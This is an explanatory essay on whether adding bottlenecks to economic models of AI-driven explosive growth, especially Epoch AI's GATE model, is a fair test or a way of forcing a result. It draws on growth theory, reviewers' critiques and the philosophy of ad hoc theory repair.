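# Adding Bottlenecks to Economic Models of Explosive Growth: Fair Test or Forced Result?

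## Explosive growth models and what a bottleneck does in them

In the economics of artificial intelligence, explosive growth means growth of world output above 30% a year, compared with roughly 3% recently. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in under three years, rather than the 23 it takes at 3%. Several economic models produce such growth once AI and robots can do most or all of the work that people now do for pay. Economists who doubt the forecast often add a bottleneck to the model, meaning an input or a step in production that is hard to expand or replace and so holds back output when everything else grows. Judging whether this addition is fair requires a little growth theory, because we have to know what the bottleneck does inside the model.

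Tom Davidson used the 30% threshold in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, make it more exact by requiring world output in a year to be at least 30% above its highest level in any earlier year, so a quick recovery from a crash doesn't count.

### Why growth is steady while labour is fixed

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that US growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years. This is somewhat puzzling, because many of the inputs to production are themselves produced. An economy can save part of its output to build more machines, buildings and computers, which economists call accumulable inputs. Human labour is not accumulable in this sense, because investing more this year does not produce more adult workers next year.

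Adding machines without adding workers brings diminishing returns. With a common textbook figure for the importance of capital (an exponent of 0.35), doubling the stock of machines raises output by only 27%, while doubling both machines and workers doubles it. Wear and tear also doubles with the stock of machines. Eventually all investment goes to replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops unless technology makes each worker more productive. In rich countries, productivity has grown this way by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution, according to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the theory. Output and capital then grow at the same rate as the effective supply of labour, and neither can grow faster for long.

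If AI can do a worker's job, labour can be accumulated too. *AI and explosive growth redux*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, treats this as the main lesson of the whole literature. In the simplest case that Trammell and Korinek describe, machines replace workers perfectly and output depends on A × K, where K is the number of machines and A is how many new machines one machine can build in a year. No input is scarce any longer, so growth continues even if technology stands still. If A keeps improving, the growth rate rises every year.

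Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how fast such an economy would grow without technological progress. Using an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, they calculate that a digital worker would cost roughly $15,000 at the hardware prices of the time. At that cost, an economy that saves 20% of its output would grow at 30% a year. They concede that with a brain estimate ten times higher, explosive growth looks unlikely at the same hardware prices. They also leave out the cost of robot bodies. The result therefore depends on a cost that nobody knows to within a factor of ten, although falling hardware prices make faster growth more likely.

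### Automated production and automated research

In the cases so far, machines take over production, the making of goods and services. They might also take over research, where the arithmetic differs because ideas get harder to find. Both reviews rely on estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which imply that each time the level of technology doubles, research effort must rise about eightfold to keep technology growing at the same rate.

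Suppose AI does all the research while people still do the production. Doubling the level of technology then doubles output and roughly doubles the supply of machines available for research. But an eightfold increase in machines is needed, so the feedback loop (better technology, more output, more research, better technology) weakens with each cycle. Automating production as well strengthens the loop, because extra machines then raise output, and the extra output provides more machines. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth keeps accelerating if output rises with at least the 0.68 power of the stock of machines, which means that doubling the machines must raise output by about 60%. At present, doubling them raises output by closer to the 27% given above. Full automation of production would bring the figure to about 100%.

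Beyond the tipping point, the equations give infinite output at a finite date, a result often called a singularity. No economy will reach infinite output, but the equations do imply that growth would accelerate for a long time before some limit they omit stopped it.

The average return to research across the whole economy may also be the wrong number to use. Trammell and Korinek note that returns appear far higher in semiconductors and software, high enough on some estimates for automated research to take off while people still work in production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network of sectors that feed one another. In their simulation, full automation of software research plus 5% automation elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. But research has bottlenecks of its own, and *The Economics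 of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers human researchers, computing power and data as candidates.

Trammell and Korinek regard the production route as robust and the research route as uncertain. This matters when adding a bottleneck, because one that slows research can leave growth through production almost unchanged.

### How the models combine tasks

Real automation arrives piecemeal, so a modeller needs a rule for combining the tasks that machines can do with the tasks they can't. The usual choice is the constant elasticity of substitution function, or CES. For three equally important tasks it looks like this:

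T = [(T₁^ρ + T₂^ρ + T₃^ρ) / 3]^(1/ρ)

Here T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the amounts of work going into each task, and T is the combined labour input. Full models have a continuum of tasks, but the logic is the same. The substitution parameter ρ determines how well an abundance of one task makes up for a shortage of another. Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how far users shift from one task to another when relative prices change. The two are related by ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

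When σ is above 1, ρ is positive and a surplus of one task can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and every task is essential. As σ approaches 0, the tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines. At the borderline, σ = 1, the function is Cobb-Douglas, and a scarce task slows output but never caps it.

Epoch AI gives a worked example in the documentation of GATE, its model of AI automation and the world economy. It starts with ρ = −0.5, or σ = 2/3, and one unit of work on every task, so that T = 1. AI then supplies unlimited labour on one third of the tasks. Infinity raised to a negative power is zero, so the first term drops out and the bracket shrinks to 2/3. The outer exponent, 1/ρ, is −2, so T rises from 1 to (2/3)^−2, or 2.25.

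Output rises by less than 2.25 times, because that figure is the increase in the combined labour input, which enters GATE's output with an exponent of 0.65. With the stock of ordinary capital unchanged, output rises about 1.7 times. This result also depends on the assumption that people stay at their old tasks. If the workers whose jobs AI has taken move to the remaining two thirds of tasks, each of those tasks gets 1.5 units of work, the labour input rises 3.375 times, and output rises about 2.2 times.

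In the example, another hour of work on the automated tasks adds nothing, so nobody will pay for it, and all labour income goes to the tasks that machines cannot do. This is an extreme case of the Baumol effect, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967. When productivity rises fast in a sector, such as farming, its products become cheaper and it shrinks as a share of the economy, while sectors where productivity rises slowly, including many services, take up a growing share, and overall growth moves towards their pace. Jones illustrates this with computers. A desktop machine now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute. He calls the slow essential tasks weak links. In Jones and Tonetti's version, in *Past Automation and Future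 A.I* (2026), even with unlimited output on every task except one, total output is no larger than the output of that one task.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) shows that when tasks are weak links (σ below 1), growth explodes only if machines take over every task. If machines take over an additional share of research tasks just once, the economy ends up richer than it would have been, but its long-run growth rate returns to where it was because human researchers are still the scarce input. If machines instead take over a constant fraction of the remaining production tasks every year without ever finishing, growth can be perfectly steady. In one of the paper's simulations of this case, labour still earns about two thirds of all income as the automated share of tasks approaches 100%.

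They found one exception, at σ = 1, where a singularity is possible with only half the tasks automated in production and in research, given suitable values for the other parameters. A small change in σ near 1 can therefore change the kind of future the model produces, and data are rarely good enough to estimate a parameter that precisely.

### Lower, later or never

A bottleneck can lower the level of output, delay an acceleration, or prevent one permanently. People in this debate often conflate these effects, and a simple formula from Erdil and Besiroglu helps to distinguish them. Suppose machines do unlimited work on the automated tasks and people spread themselves evenly over the rest. If f is the share of tasks left to people, output is f^((1−ρ)/ρ) times its starting value. When ρ = −1, or σ = 1/2, this multiplier is 1/f².

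If machines take over 90% of tasks and then stop, f is 0.1 and output ends up 100 times higher. With a stronger bottleneck (ρ = −2), it ends up about 32 times higher. In both cases, growth then returns to its old rate. Economists call a one-time gain like this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect, which lasts. Growth can still be explosive while a level effect is happening. A hundredfold rise means growth of 31% a year if it is spread over 17 years, and 12% a year if it is spread over 40. Erdil and Besiroglu do not rely heavily on this argument, which generously assumes that machines can do unlimited work. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

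**Delay.** Now suppose machines take over one percentage point of the original tasks each year until none remain, again with ρ = −1 and no other source of progress. Output grows by 2% in the first year and 4% halfway through. Growth reaches 23% when a tenth of the tasks are left and passes 30% only in year 93, even though the pace of automation never changes. An observer in year 50 would have seen half a century of ordinary growth and might well conclude that the weak links had prevented explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti find the same pattern in a much richer model, where growth explodes only once the last weak links are gone, decades from now even in their faster calibration. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough.

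**Prevention.** If the schedule stays the same but a tenth of the tasks stay with people forever, growth peaks at 21% and then falls, never crossing the 30% line. If only a twentieth of the tasks stay with people, growth exceeds 30% for three years before the economy stalls at 400 times its starting output. Whether the bottleneck prevents explosive growth therefore depends on whether 10% or 5% of tasks stay with people, and on whether they do so forever or only for a long time. The first fifty years of data would not distinguish these cases.

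Full automation does not remove every barrier either. Aghion and colleagues note that useful ideas may simply run out, in which case AI would make researchers better at searching without giving them more to find. Physical laws also restrict some essential processes, such as the conversion of heat into power. Limits like these must bind eventually, but it is unclear at what level of output. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy and land leave room for output to grow about a hundredfold, even with no gain in efficiency. At 30% a year, that growth would take more than 17 years. A barrier can therefore rule out endless growth and still allow an explosion by the definition used here.

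### A bottleneck left out is a bottleneck set to zero

Leaving a bottleneck out of a growth model is also an assumption that needs defending. GATE's production function includes inputs that nobody can accumulate, such as land and natural resources, with an exponent, μ, for their importance. Epoch AI sets μ to zero by default. Omitting the land term from a model is mathematically the same as setting μ to zero, but the reader cannot see the assumption.

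Leaving natural resources out of a growth model can change its result greatly or hardly at all, depending on whether research is automated. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in the economy below 5% but above zero. If machines can do all the work in production, technology improves at a constant rate, and the resource share is exactly zero, the growth rate rises without limit. With a share of 5%, it settles at 20 times the rate of technological progress, so the economy grows by 20% a year if technology improves by 1% a year. That is extraordinarily fast by historical standards, but not explosive. If research is automated as well, however, a 5% share no longer prevents runaway growth in their equations.

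Believers in explosive growth who leave land out of their models have therefore set it at 0%, and they need to justify that number just as sceptics need to justify 5% or 20%. When a modeller adds a bottleneck, what would show that it corrects a real omission, and what would show that the modeller chose it, or its strength, for the answer it gives?

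## Epoch AI's three added bottlenecks and the objection they raised

In March 2025 Epoch AI released GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), which joins a technical model of AI progress to an economic model of the world. Anyone can change its settings on a public website. The default settings gave growth so fast that the model's builders did not believe it. They added three bottlenecks and still got explosive growth with all three turned on together. They then asked whether adding more bottlenecks would just be a way of choosing the answer.

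### From chips to growth

GATE has three modules, for compute, automation and production. The compute module turns spending into effective compute, which is the number of operations the world's AI chips can perform multiplied by a factor for how efficiently software uses them. Money can go into more chips or into research on better chips or algorithms. Research brings diminishing returns, and costs rise steeply when chip production expands fast.

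In the automation module, part of the compute goes into training, and more training lets AI systems do a larger share of the tasks that people are paid for. By default, this share starts at 10%. It begins to rise once training compute reaches about 10^30.5 operations and hits 100% at 10^36.5, so each tenfold increase in between adds about 15 percentage points. The largest training run at the start of the simulation uses 5 × 10^25 operations. Letting trained systems work longer on hard problems can make up for a training shortfall of up to about 300-fold. Epoch AI acknowledges that these figures are guesses. The one for full automation comes from rough comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and its plausible range is 10^33 to 10^41 operations.

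In the production module, the rest of the compute runs "digital workers" on the automated tasks. GATE combines their work with human work through the CES function, with ρ = −0.65, so tasks are weak links. It then combines total labour with ordinary capital to give world output. Some of that output pays for more chips and research, which closes the feedback loop. GATE holds general technology constant, so the economy can grow only by adding workers (human or digital) and capital.

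In GATE, a social planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment. "Social planner" is economists' term for a single imaginary decision-maker, who here tries to make the average household as well off as possible over time. By default, the planner knows from the start that AI will eventually do every task.

### Growth of 23% in 2027

Andrei Potlogea, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI set out the results in June 2025. At GATE's default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70%. They had expected explosive growth from full automation, since GATE allows labour to be accumulated, but they had not expected growth to be this fast well before full automation.

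This looks odd given the weak links. If 30% of tasks get unlimited digital labour and displaced workers move to the other 70%, GATE's default exponents imply that output rises to about 1.8 times its previous level with the capital stock unchanged. That is a fairly modest one-time gain, but spread over three years it is growth of 22% a year. Automation moves at about that speed in GATE because the planner foresees it and invests heavily. The growth rate at any given share of automation therefore depends heavily on how fast the economy passes through that share. Anything that slows automation will lower growth at the 30% or 40% mark, even if it doesn't change how much is eventually automated.

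Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, put growth during the transition at 2 to 20 times the recent rate of 3%, but advised readers not to treat the results as precise predictions. The model predicted world growth of 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho called this "far too aggressive to be plausible" and considered what the model might be missing that would lower the figure.

### The three brakes

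**The R&D wedge.** Rivals often copy a company's better algorithms, so the company collects only part of the benefit and spends less on research than would be worthwhile for society. The default planner counts the benefits to everyone, so the wedge is added to make it undervalue research. With a wedge of 10, the planner treats each dollar of research spending as if it were ten cents. It plans the whole simulation on this mistaken valuation and never corrects it.

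GATE's diminishing returns to research spending make this less severe than it sounds. Research spending has an exponent of only 0.14 in the equation for progress, so dividing spending by ten lowers the planner's expected rate of progress by about 28%. That may be why Potlogea and Ho found that the wedge alone barely changed AI investment in the first year.

It is slightly unclear how the wedge works in practice. In the technical paper, Epoch AI describes a planner with wrong beliefs in a world where research is as productive as ever. In the documentation, Epoch AI says the formula also lowers the returns to society, and calls the add-on "quite conservative" for that reason. The second version would slow growth more.

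**Investor uncertainty.** The planner is no longer sure that full automation is possible. It considers several paths that look identical at first and then level off at different ceilings. In the documentation's example, it starts with a 50% chance that AI can never do more than half of all tasks, a 30% chance of a ceiling at 80%, and a 20% chance of no ceiling. Once automation passes 50%, the planner drops the first possibility and splits its 50% equally between the other two, which gives 55% and 45%. (Bayes' rule would give 60% and 40%.) Past 80%, it is certain that full automation is possible. Until then it invests more cautiously, because much of the money might go into chips that never have enough tasks to run.

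**Labour that cannot move.** By default, a worker whose task AI takes over moves immediately, and at no cost, to a task that AI can't do yet, which eases the labour shortage in those tasks. The alternative setting stops workers from ever changing task. Epoch AI considers neither realistic and offers them as two ends of a range.

The effect of this setting is easy to work out. Suppose again that digital workers are unlimited on every automated task and that the stock of ordinary capital does not change. With GATE's default exponents, output compared with an economy without AI would be:

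| Share of tasks automated | Workers move freely | Workers never move |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 40% | 2.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 80% | 14 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 45 times | 10 times |
| 99% | about 2,000 times | 100 times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

At 40% automation, preventing displaced workers from moving to other tasks removes about half of the gain. At 100% automation, it removes none of the gain, because there are no tasks left for them to move to.

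Potlogea and Ho list all three as add-ons, and so does the current documentation. The technical paper lists only the wedge and the uncertainty, and describes labour mobility as a separate setting. The label matters little because, as with the land term, switching off the labour friction is itself an assumption, here that workers move freely.

### The combined run and the worry about forcing it

For the combined run, Potlogea and Ho set the wedge at 10, gave the planner even odds of a ceiling at 30% or at 100%, and stopped workers from moving. World growth was then 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks. In the default run, growth had already passed 20% with 30% of tasks automated, so the bottlenecks clearly slowed growth. But an economy growing at 12% still doubles about every six years, which Potlogea and Ho compare to the peak years of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century.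 Growth also still became explosive around full automation.

Epoch AI's researchers accept that GATE must be missing some important bottlenecks, since no single model can include them all. But they questioned "whether we're forcing the model to produce a particular desired outcome" by adding more. Someone who thinks 23% is absurd and adds bottlenecks until the model gives 4% has learned nothing about the economy from that result. The researchers left the add-ons off by default for the same reason. They wanted to see what a standard growth model implies once it includes AI, without pushing it towards particular numbers.

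This worry is fair, and Epoch AI deserves credit for raising it against its own additions. Leaving the add-ons off protects the default run from one kind of tuning, but it also leaves that run with perfectly mobile workers and an all-knowing investor, which hardly anyone considers realistic.

### Why the explosion survived

Potlogea and Ho take the combined run as a sign that their findings are robust. The problem is the kind of bottlenecks they chose, not their severity. A complete ban on changing jobs is as harsh as that friction can be, and a wedge of 10 is above the default value of 8.

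In the uncertainty add-on, the ceilings on automation exist only in the planner's beliefs. Epoch AI explains that the true path always follows the highest ceiling the planner considers possible, which was 100% in the combined run. Automation was therefore never going to stop at 30%, although the planner thought it might. Because the planner considered only two ceilings, it became certain of full automation as soon as automation passed 30%. By the 40% mark, where growth was 12%, the only remaining effects of its earlier caution were a smaller stock of chips and less research.

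The wedge has a similar weakness. It slows progress in chips and algorithms but doesn't change their final limits, which are very generous in GATE. A digital worker on the hardest task needs 10^24 operations a year, which takes about a million dollars' worth of chips at the simulation's starting prices. In GATE, chips can become up to 100,000 times better value and software up to 10,000 times more efficient. If both reached those limits, the same worker would need a tenth of a cent's worth of chips. A planner who underrates research takes longer to approach that figure, but the cost can still fall enormously.

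As the table shows, the labour setting also has less effect as the last tasks are automated. All three add-ons can therefore delay an explosion, but none is well suited to preventing one. Enough delay could in principle have spread the gains over so long a period that growth never reached 30%, so it was worth checking that this didn't happen. But once every task is certain to be automated and digital workers are on course to cost almost nothing, it would have been more surprising if the explosion had disappeared.

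GATE has settings that could have provided a harder test. According to the documentation, a user can impose a real ceiling by making the planner certain of it, for example by putting 100% probability on a maximum of 80%. Epoch AI says that results up to the ceiling generally look similar as long as it is high enough, and the table suggests why. With mobile workers, a ceiling of 80% still lets output increase 14-fold, enough for ten years of growth at 30%. With a ceiling of 30% and workers who can't move, output could increase only 1.4-fold, or a little over a year's worth of explosive growth, though it would rise somewhat further as ordinary capital caught up. Potlogea and Ho included this 30% ceiling in their combined run, but only as a possibility for investors to worry about. If they had made it a real limit, the explosive growth would almost certainly have disappeared.

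The other unused setting is μ, the exponent on land and natural resources. Potlogea and Ho do not list it among their changes for the combined run, so it presumably stayed at zero. Raising it would have been a further test, though not a severe one. At 0.3, the highest value Epoch AI suggests, a thousandfold increase in both labour and capital would still raise output about 126 times. Resources enter GATE through a Cobb-Douglas function, so they can slow growth but cannot cap output. The default model's only absolute cap is on heat from computing, and it allows about twenty billion times as much computing as the economy initially has for running AI.

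The combined run is therefore evidence against the view that slow retraining, nervous investors or underfunded research will keep growth near 3%. In GATE, growth is still 12% with all these frictions combined, before half of all tasks are automated. The run doesn't test the view that machines will never do the last tenth of tasks, or that energy and land will become strict limits, because it assumes that neither is true.

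Potlogea and Ho draw a milder conclusion than the word "robust" might suggest. They argue against extreme confidence on either side, such as a probability below 1% or above 99% that growth above 30% a year will be possible by the end of the century. That conclusion would be easy to accept even without the combined run.

### How far to trust the numbers

Even with the added bottlenecks, GATE still predicts an explosion around full automation, but Epoch AI warns that the model is likely to predict poorly near that point and after it. One reason is that training has value in GATE mainly because it automates more tasks. When no tasks remain, spending on training falls to zero, although better AI might well do useful things that no human can do. The figure of 12% at 40% automation deserves more weight than the explosion because it falls within the range GATE was built to study.

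The computer may also not have found the right answer. GATE is too complicated to solve with algebra, so the software guesses a plan for the planner, changes it slightly in whichever direction makes households better off, and repeats this until the improvements stop. This can go wrong, and Epoch AI recommends changing the settings slightly whenever a result looks strange, to see whether it changes a lot. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, published about a year after the release, describes a model with more than forty parameters and add-ons that can make the simulation "especially unstable". The combined run uses every add-on, and Potlogea and Ho report it for a single group of settings. Nothing suggests that the 12% is a numerical accident, but a few neighbouring runs, say with wedges of 5 and 20 and different odds on the ceiling, would have made it much easier to trust.

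### What the reviewers wanted changed

Before the release, Epoch AI asked two outsiders for detailed reviews, and their assessments differed. In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub admired the model and thought it could appear in a leading economics journal. His main reservation was about ρ. GATE uses one value for every pair of tasks and keeps it fixed for the whole simulation, but the relationship between people and AI will change as AI improves. An AI system that handles routine work makes an experienced professional more valuable, while a later system may supervise or replace that professional. Golub suspected that many of GATE's qualitative predictions might be "fragile to a dynamic rho", or to large differences in ρ across the economy.

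With 90% of tasks automated and workers free to move, the table gives a 45-fold rise in output. If ρ had drifted down to −2 by then, because the last tasks were unusually hard to do without, the rise would be about ninefold. At full automation the drift would make no difference, since digital workers can then expand every task at once. Golub's criticism therefore applies most to the results for partial automation, including the 12%, which was the more credible figure. The explosion at full automation hardly depends on ρ, but Epoch AI trusts the model least there.

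Two of Golub's other suggestions bear directly on the add-ons. GATE has a fixed list of tasks, and he asked what would happen if new ones appeared as AI took over the old ones, such as taking part in trials of drugs that AI has developed. If people kept finding such work, full automation might keep being delayed, which would slow growth in a way the combined run did not include.

He also thought the R&D wedge might have the wrong sign. Companies that expect one winner to take most of the market may spend too much on research to get there first, and they don't bear the risks their systems create for everyone else. A wedge with the opposite sign would speed up growth in the model.

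Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought GATE was far too slow. In his review, published by Epoch AI as *Comments from Ryan*, he called some of its assumptions about AI research and chip production "fatal" because they effectively ignored AI that works faster or better than people. The website's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median forecast. He spent about three hours on the review, skimmed parts of the paper, and was unsure how GATE handled several of the points he raised, so the review is a strongly held first impression rather than a worked-out critique. It does show that whether a model needs "taming" depends on the baseline, since Greenblatt considered GATE's default run tame already.

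The harshest comments came later, from economists. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast, Benzell and Fradkin (2025) put the chance of world growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper hardly changed their estimate. (Seth Benzell had given feedback on the model while Epoch AI was building it.) Like Golub, they objected to the single ρ, which requires someone to know how well trimming a hedge can substitute for driving a bus. They said that most pairs of tasks may be easy to substitute but the few that aren't will hold back growth, so an average can mislead. They also wanted the fixed natural factor to be a strong complement to everything else, so that it would limit output more as other inputs grew. Of all the changes that reviewers proposed, this one comes closest to being able to stop explosive growth.

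Benzell also tried to prevent explosive growth by choosing the most pessimistic settings the website allowed, but still got growth of about 10% a year around 2030. He argued that a model like this should at least allow for the possibility that growth doesn't take off. He does not say whether he tried a low ceiling on automation, which by the arithmetic above should have prevented the explosion. But most people who test GATE will do roughly what he did and move the sliders to the end, so the slider ranges Epoch AI chose limit how pessimistic a scenario they can test.

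## Whether an implausible forecast is a good reason to change the model

GATE's builders saw a forecast of 23% growth for 2027, judged it absurd, and looked for missing factors that would slow growth. This reaction is natural, and a short calculation shows that it can also be rational.

Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 20% next year. Based on everything else we know, such as recent growth, investment plans and the number of power stations under construction, we put the chance at 2%. Let p be the probability that the model is adequate, meaning that its forecast for next year is the one we should adopt. The overall chance of growth above 20% must be at least 0.9 × p, even if such growth is impossible whenever the model is inadequate. If the overall chance is 2%, p can be at most 0.02/0.9, or about 2.2%. If we instead use the one-in-a-thousand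 estimate that Benzell and Fradkin gave for 2027, p can be at most about 0.1%.

Nobody can consistently believe both that the model is probably right about next year and that its forecast for that year is implausible. The evidence against very fast growth next year is strong, which favors giving up the first belief. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast world growth of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, as Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*. The IMF assumed that the boom in AI demand would moderate. That assumption may turn out to be wrong, but it would take a far larger error in the forecast for growth to reach 20%.

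Waiting for the data would lead to much the same conclusion. Someone who starts with even odds on the model, and gives growth above 20% a 1% chance if the model is wrong, should lower their probability for the model to about 9% after a single year of ordinary growth. A modeller who changes the model now is acting on data that will almost certainly arrive.

### Which assumption to blame

The calculation shows that something in the model is wrong, but not which of the model's dozens of assumptions is at fault. This difficulty is called the Duhem–Quine problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who described it in physics in the early twentieth century, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who later extended it to all knowledge. Duhem wrote that a failed prediction shows there is at least one error among the assumptions behind it, "but where this error lies is just what it does not tell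 us" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*).

The encyclopedia's classic example comes from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit didn't fit the theory either, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. But Vulcan didn't exist. The error was in Newton's theory, and nobody could explain Mercury's orbit satisfactorily until Einstein developed general relativity.

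In GATE, the best plan for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, or 24% of world output, whereas OpenAI's Stargate project, which seemed huge at the time, came to $500 billion. Adding the R&D wedge and investor uncertainty only reduced the figure to about 15% of output. Potlogea and Ho list several other explanations, including fear of regulation or of heavy taxes on AI profits, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and conformism among investors, but admit that it is "hard to pin down the main culprit". They also take the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little, in which case the gap would not be due to an error in the model.

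That fits badly with their treatment of the growth forecast. The enormous investment is a large part of why growth in GATE is so fast, so if 23% growth is a reason to doubt the model, $25 trillion of investment should be one too. But the connection can also be used to defend GATE. The real world has not put a quarter of its output into AI, so ordinary growth in 2027 won't refute the claim that growth would be 23% if it had. The false assumption may be that investors behave like GATE's all-knowing planner.

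A modeller could lower a forecast of next year's growth to 3% by making investors much more cautious, which only delays an explosion, or by capping automation permanently at a low level, which can prevent one. Next year's data may fit both changes equally well. If so, the data give no reason to choose the cap, and the modeller can pick whichever change gives the expected long-run answer. Quine thought that people usually make the smallest change they can to their least central beliefs, but that doesn't help much here because economists disagree about which beliefs are central. A permanent cap is a small change for someone who starts from 150 years of steady growth, but a huge one for someone who starts from the idea that machines can be workers.

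### Growth next year and growth ever

Much of the dispute comes from confusing doubt that explosive growth will happen next year with doubt that it can ever happen. We doubt 20% growth next year because of things we can measure now, like the number of chips and factories and how fast companies are adding to them. A modeller can fairly use these data as evidence against a model. But the model is meant to help answer whether explosive growth can ever happen, so a modeller who rejects every version that allows it has assumed the answer.

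In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, the report that used the 30% threshold, Davidson (2021) puts more weight on the recent record of steady growth when forecasting the near future. For longer periods, he gives increasing weight to the past 10,000 years, over which growth has sped up a great deal. He accepts that the lack of any sign of an explosion in today's economic statistics is evidence against one within the next couple of decades, but he thinks it is weak evidence about later periods.

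Davidson also rejects the argument that 30% growth is too far outside past experience. By that reasoning, people in the past would have ruled out the 0.3% growth of 1400 and the 3% growth of 1900, each higher than anything seen before. These two rises don't show that a third is coming, but they do make lack of precedent a fairly weak argument against one within a century. It is still a much better argument against one within a year.

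Economists often rely on precedent in long-run forecasts too. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 69 leading economists, run from October 2025 to February 2026. In one scenario, by 2030 AI runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Even in that scenario, the median forecast for US growth in 2050 was 3.5% a year, and the economists' 80% range ran from 1% to 7%. To explain their growth forecasts, some wrote that no developed economy had ever sustained double-digit growth. Others pointed out that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build.

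These reasons should not carry the same weight in a model. Construction times are measurable, so a modeller can add them and see how they affect growth. Lack of precedent may justify a low starting probability, but it doesn't identify a mechanism to add. If the modeller adds bottlenecks until growth in 2050 comes out at 3.5%, the model merely reproduces the survey's answer.

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a sceptical essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, also mixes claims a modeller can examine with personal doubt. It argues that the returns to research will shrink, and that increasing returns in one firm or city need not add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. Its author also struggles to imagine sustained growth ever reaching 30%, which tells readers the author's view but is no reason to change an equation.

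### Why a repaired model adds no evidence

Suppose you give explosive growth this century a 10% chance, and a colleague then shows you a model in which growth stays at 4%. How much this should change your estimate depends on how your colleague built the model. If your colleague was going to keep adding bottlenecks until growth fell to 4%, the model would have shown 4% whether or not explosive growth was coming, so your estimate should stay at 10%.

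Suppose instead that your colleague set the bottlenecks from outside evidence before running the model, and could have got a different answer. If this procedure gives low growth 80% of the time when explosive growth isn't coming and 40% of the time when it is, then a low-growth result is evidence against explosive growth, and the probability you assign to it should fall from 10% to about 5%. The equations and the 4% result could be identical in both cases.

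Repairing a model can make a forecast worse, because it is easy to count the same doubt twice. A sceptic might give explosive growth a 10% chance, build that doubt into the model, and then drop to 5% because the output seems to confirm it. Someone who expects explosive growth can make the same mistake by adding feedback loops until the model produces it.

Leaving the model alone and discounting its result is often more honest. Davidson does this with bottlenecks that his models omit, such as regulation, the extraction of materials and slow physical experiments. He puts the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at less than 50%, and says he has spent very little time on the question. After allowing for this and other objections, he gives a chance of more than one in three that AI able to replace human workers would lead to explosive growth. Readers who disagree can substitute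 their own number, which would be much harder if he had built the same judgement into the model as the strength of a bottleneck.

### Popper and Lakatos on ad hoc repairs

Philosophers of science call a repair ad hoc when its only purpose is to save a theory from a failed prediction. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Karl Popper proposed that an added assumption must make the theory easier to test. In 1970, Imre Lakatos applied a standard to whole series of repairs. He called a series progressive if the repairs predict something new and at least some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if they only absorb one failure after another. Neptune passes both tests, because astronomers found the planet where the repair predicted it would be. Vulcan passes Popper's test, because astronomers could look for it too, but the prediction failed, so it lacked the success Lakatos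 required.

By these standards, a bottleneck is ad hoc if all it does is lower growth, whereas a real mechanism has other predictable effects. Suppose machines take over 30% of tasks and do ten times as much work on them, while people keep doing the rest. With GATE's ρ of −0.65, the automated tasks' share of all payments for work falls from 30% to about 9%. If tasks could easily replace one another (ρ = 0.2, say), it would rise to about 40%. A sceptic who relies on weak links must therefore expect the share to fall, and spending data could prove the sceptic wrong. A permanent cap at 90% of tasks is far harder to test, because it predicts nothing distinctive until machines get close to 90%, and if they pass it, the sceptic can raise the cap to 95%.

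Believers in explosive growth have also changed their models, most importantly to account for the twentieth century. In some models, more output supports more people, who have more ideas, which raise output again. These models fit the growth record of the past 10,000 years quite well. One of them, by Davidson's colleague David Roodman, gives 2043 as its median date for the first year of explosive growth. But they imply that growth should have kept accelerating through the twentieth century, and it didn't. The usual fix is to add the demographic transition. From about 1880, people in developed countries had fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer meant extra workers.

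This is much better than an invented excuse, because the fall in fertility is well documented. The mechanism also has some independent support. Davidson cites the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five isolated regions and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC. A perfect match would occur by chance once in 120 times. But growth around the Industrial Revolution was faster than Roodman's model can easily explain.

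Economists also knew that growth had stopped accelerating before they made the repair, so fitting that fact can't confirm the repair. Davidson warns against trusting these models too much, since economists designed them to explain long-run patterns. The models do make a new prediction that growth will accelerate again once AI makes labour accumulable. This is bold enough to satisfy Lakatos if it comes true, but nobody can check it yet.

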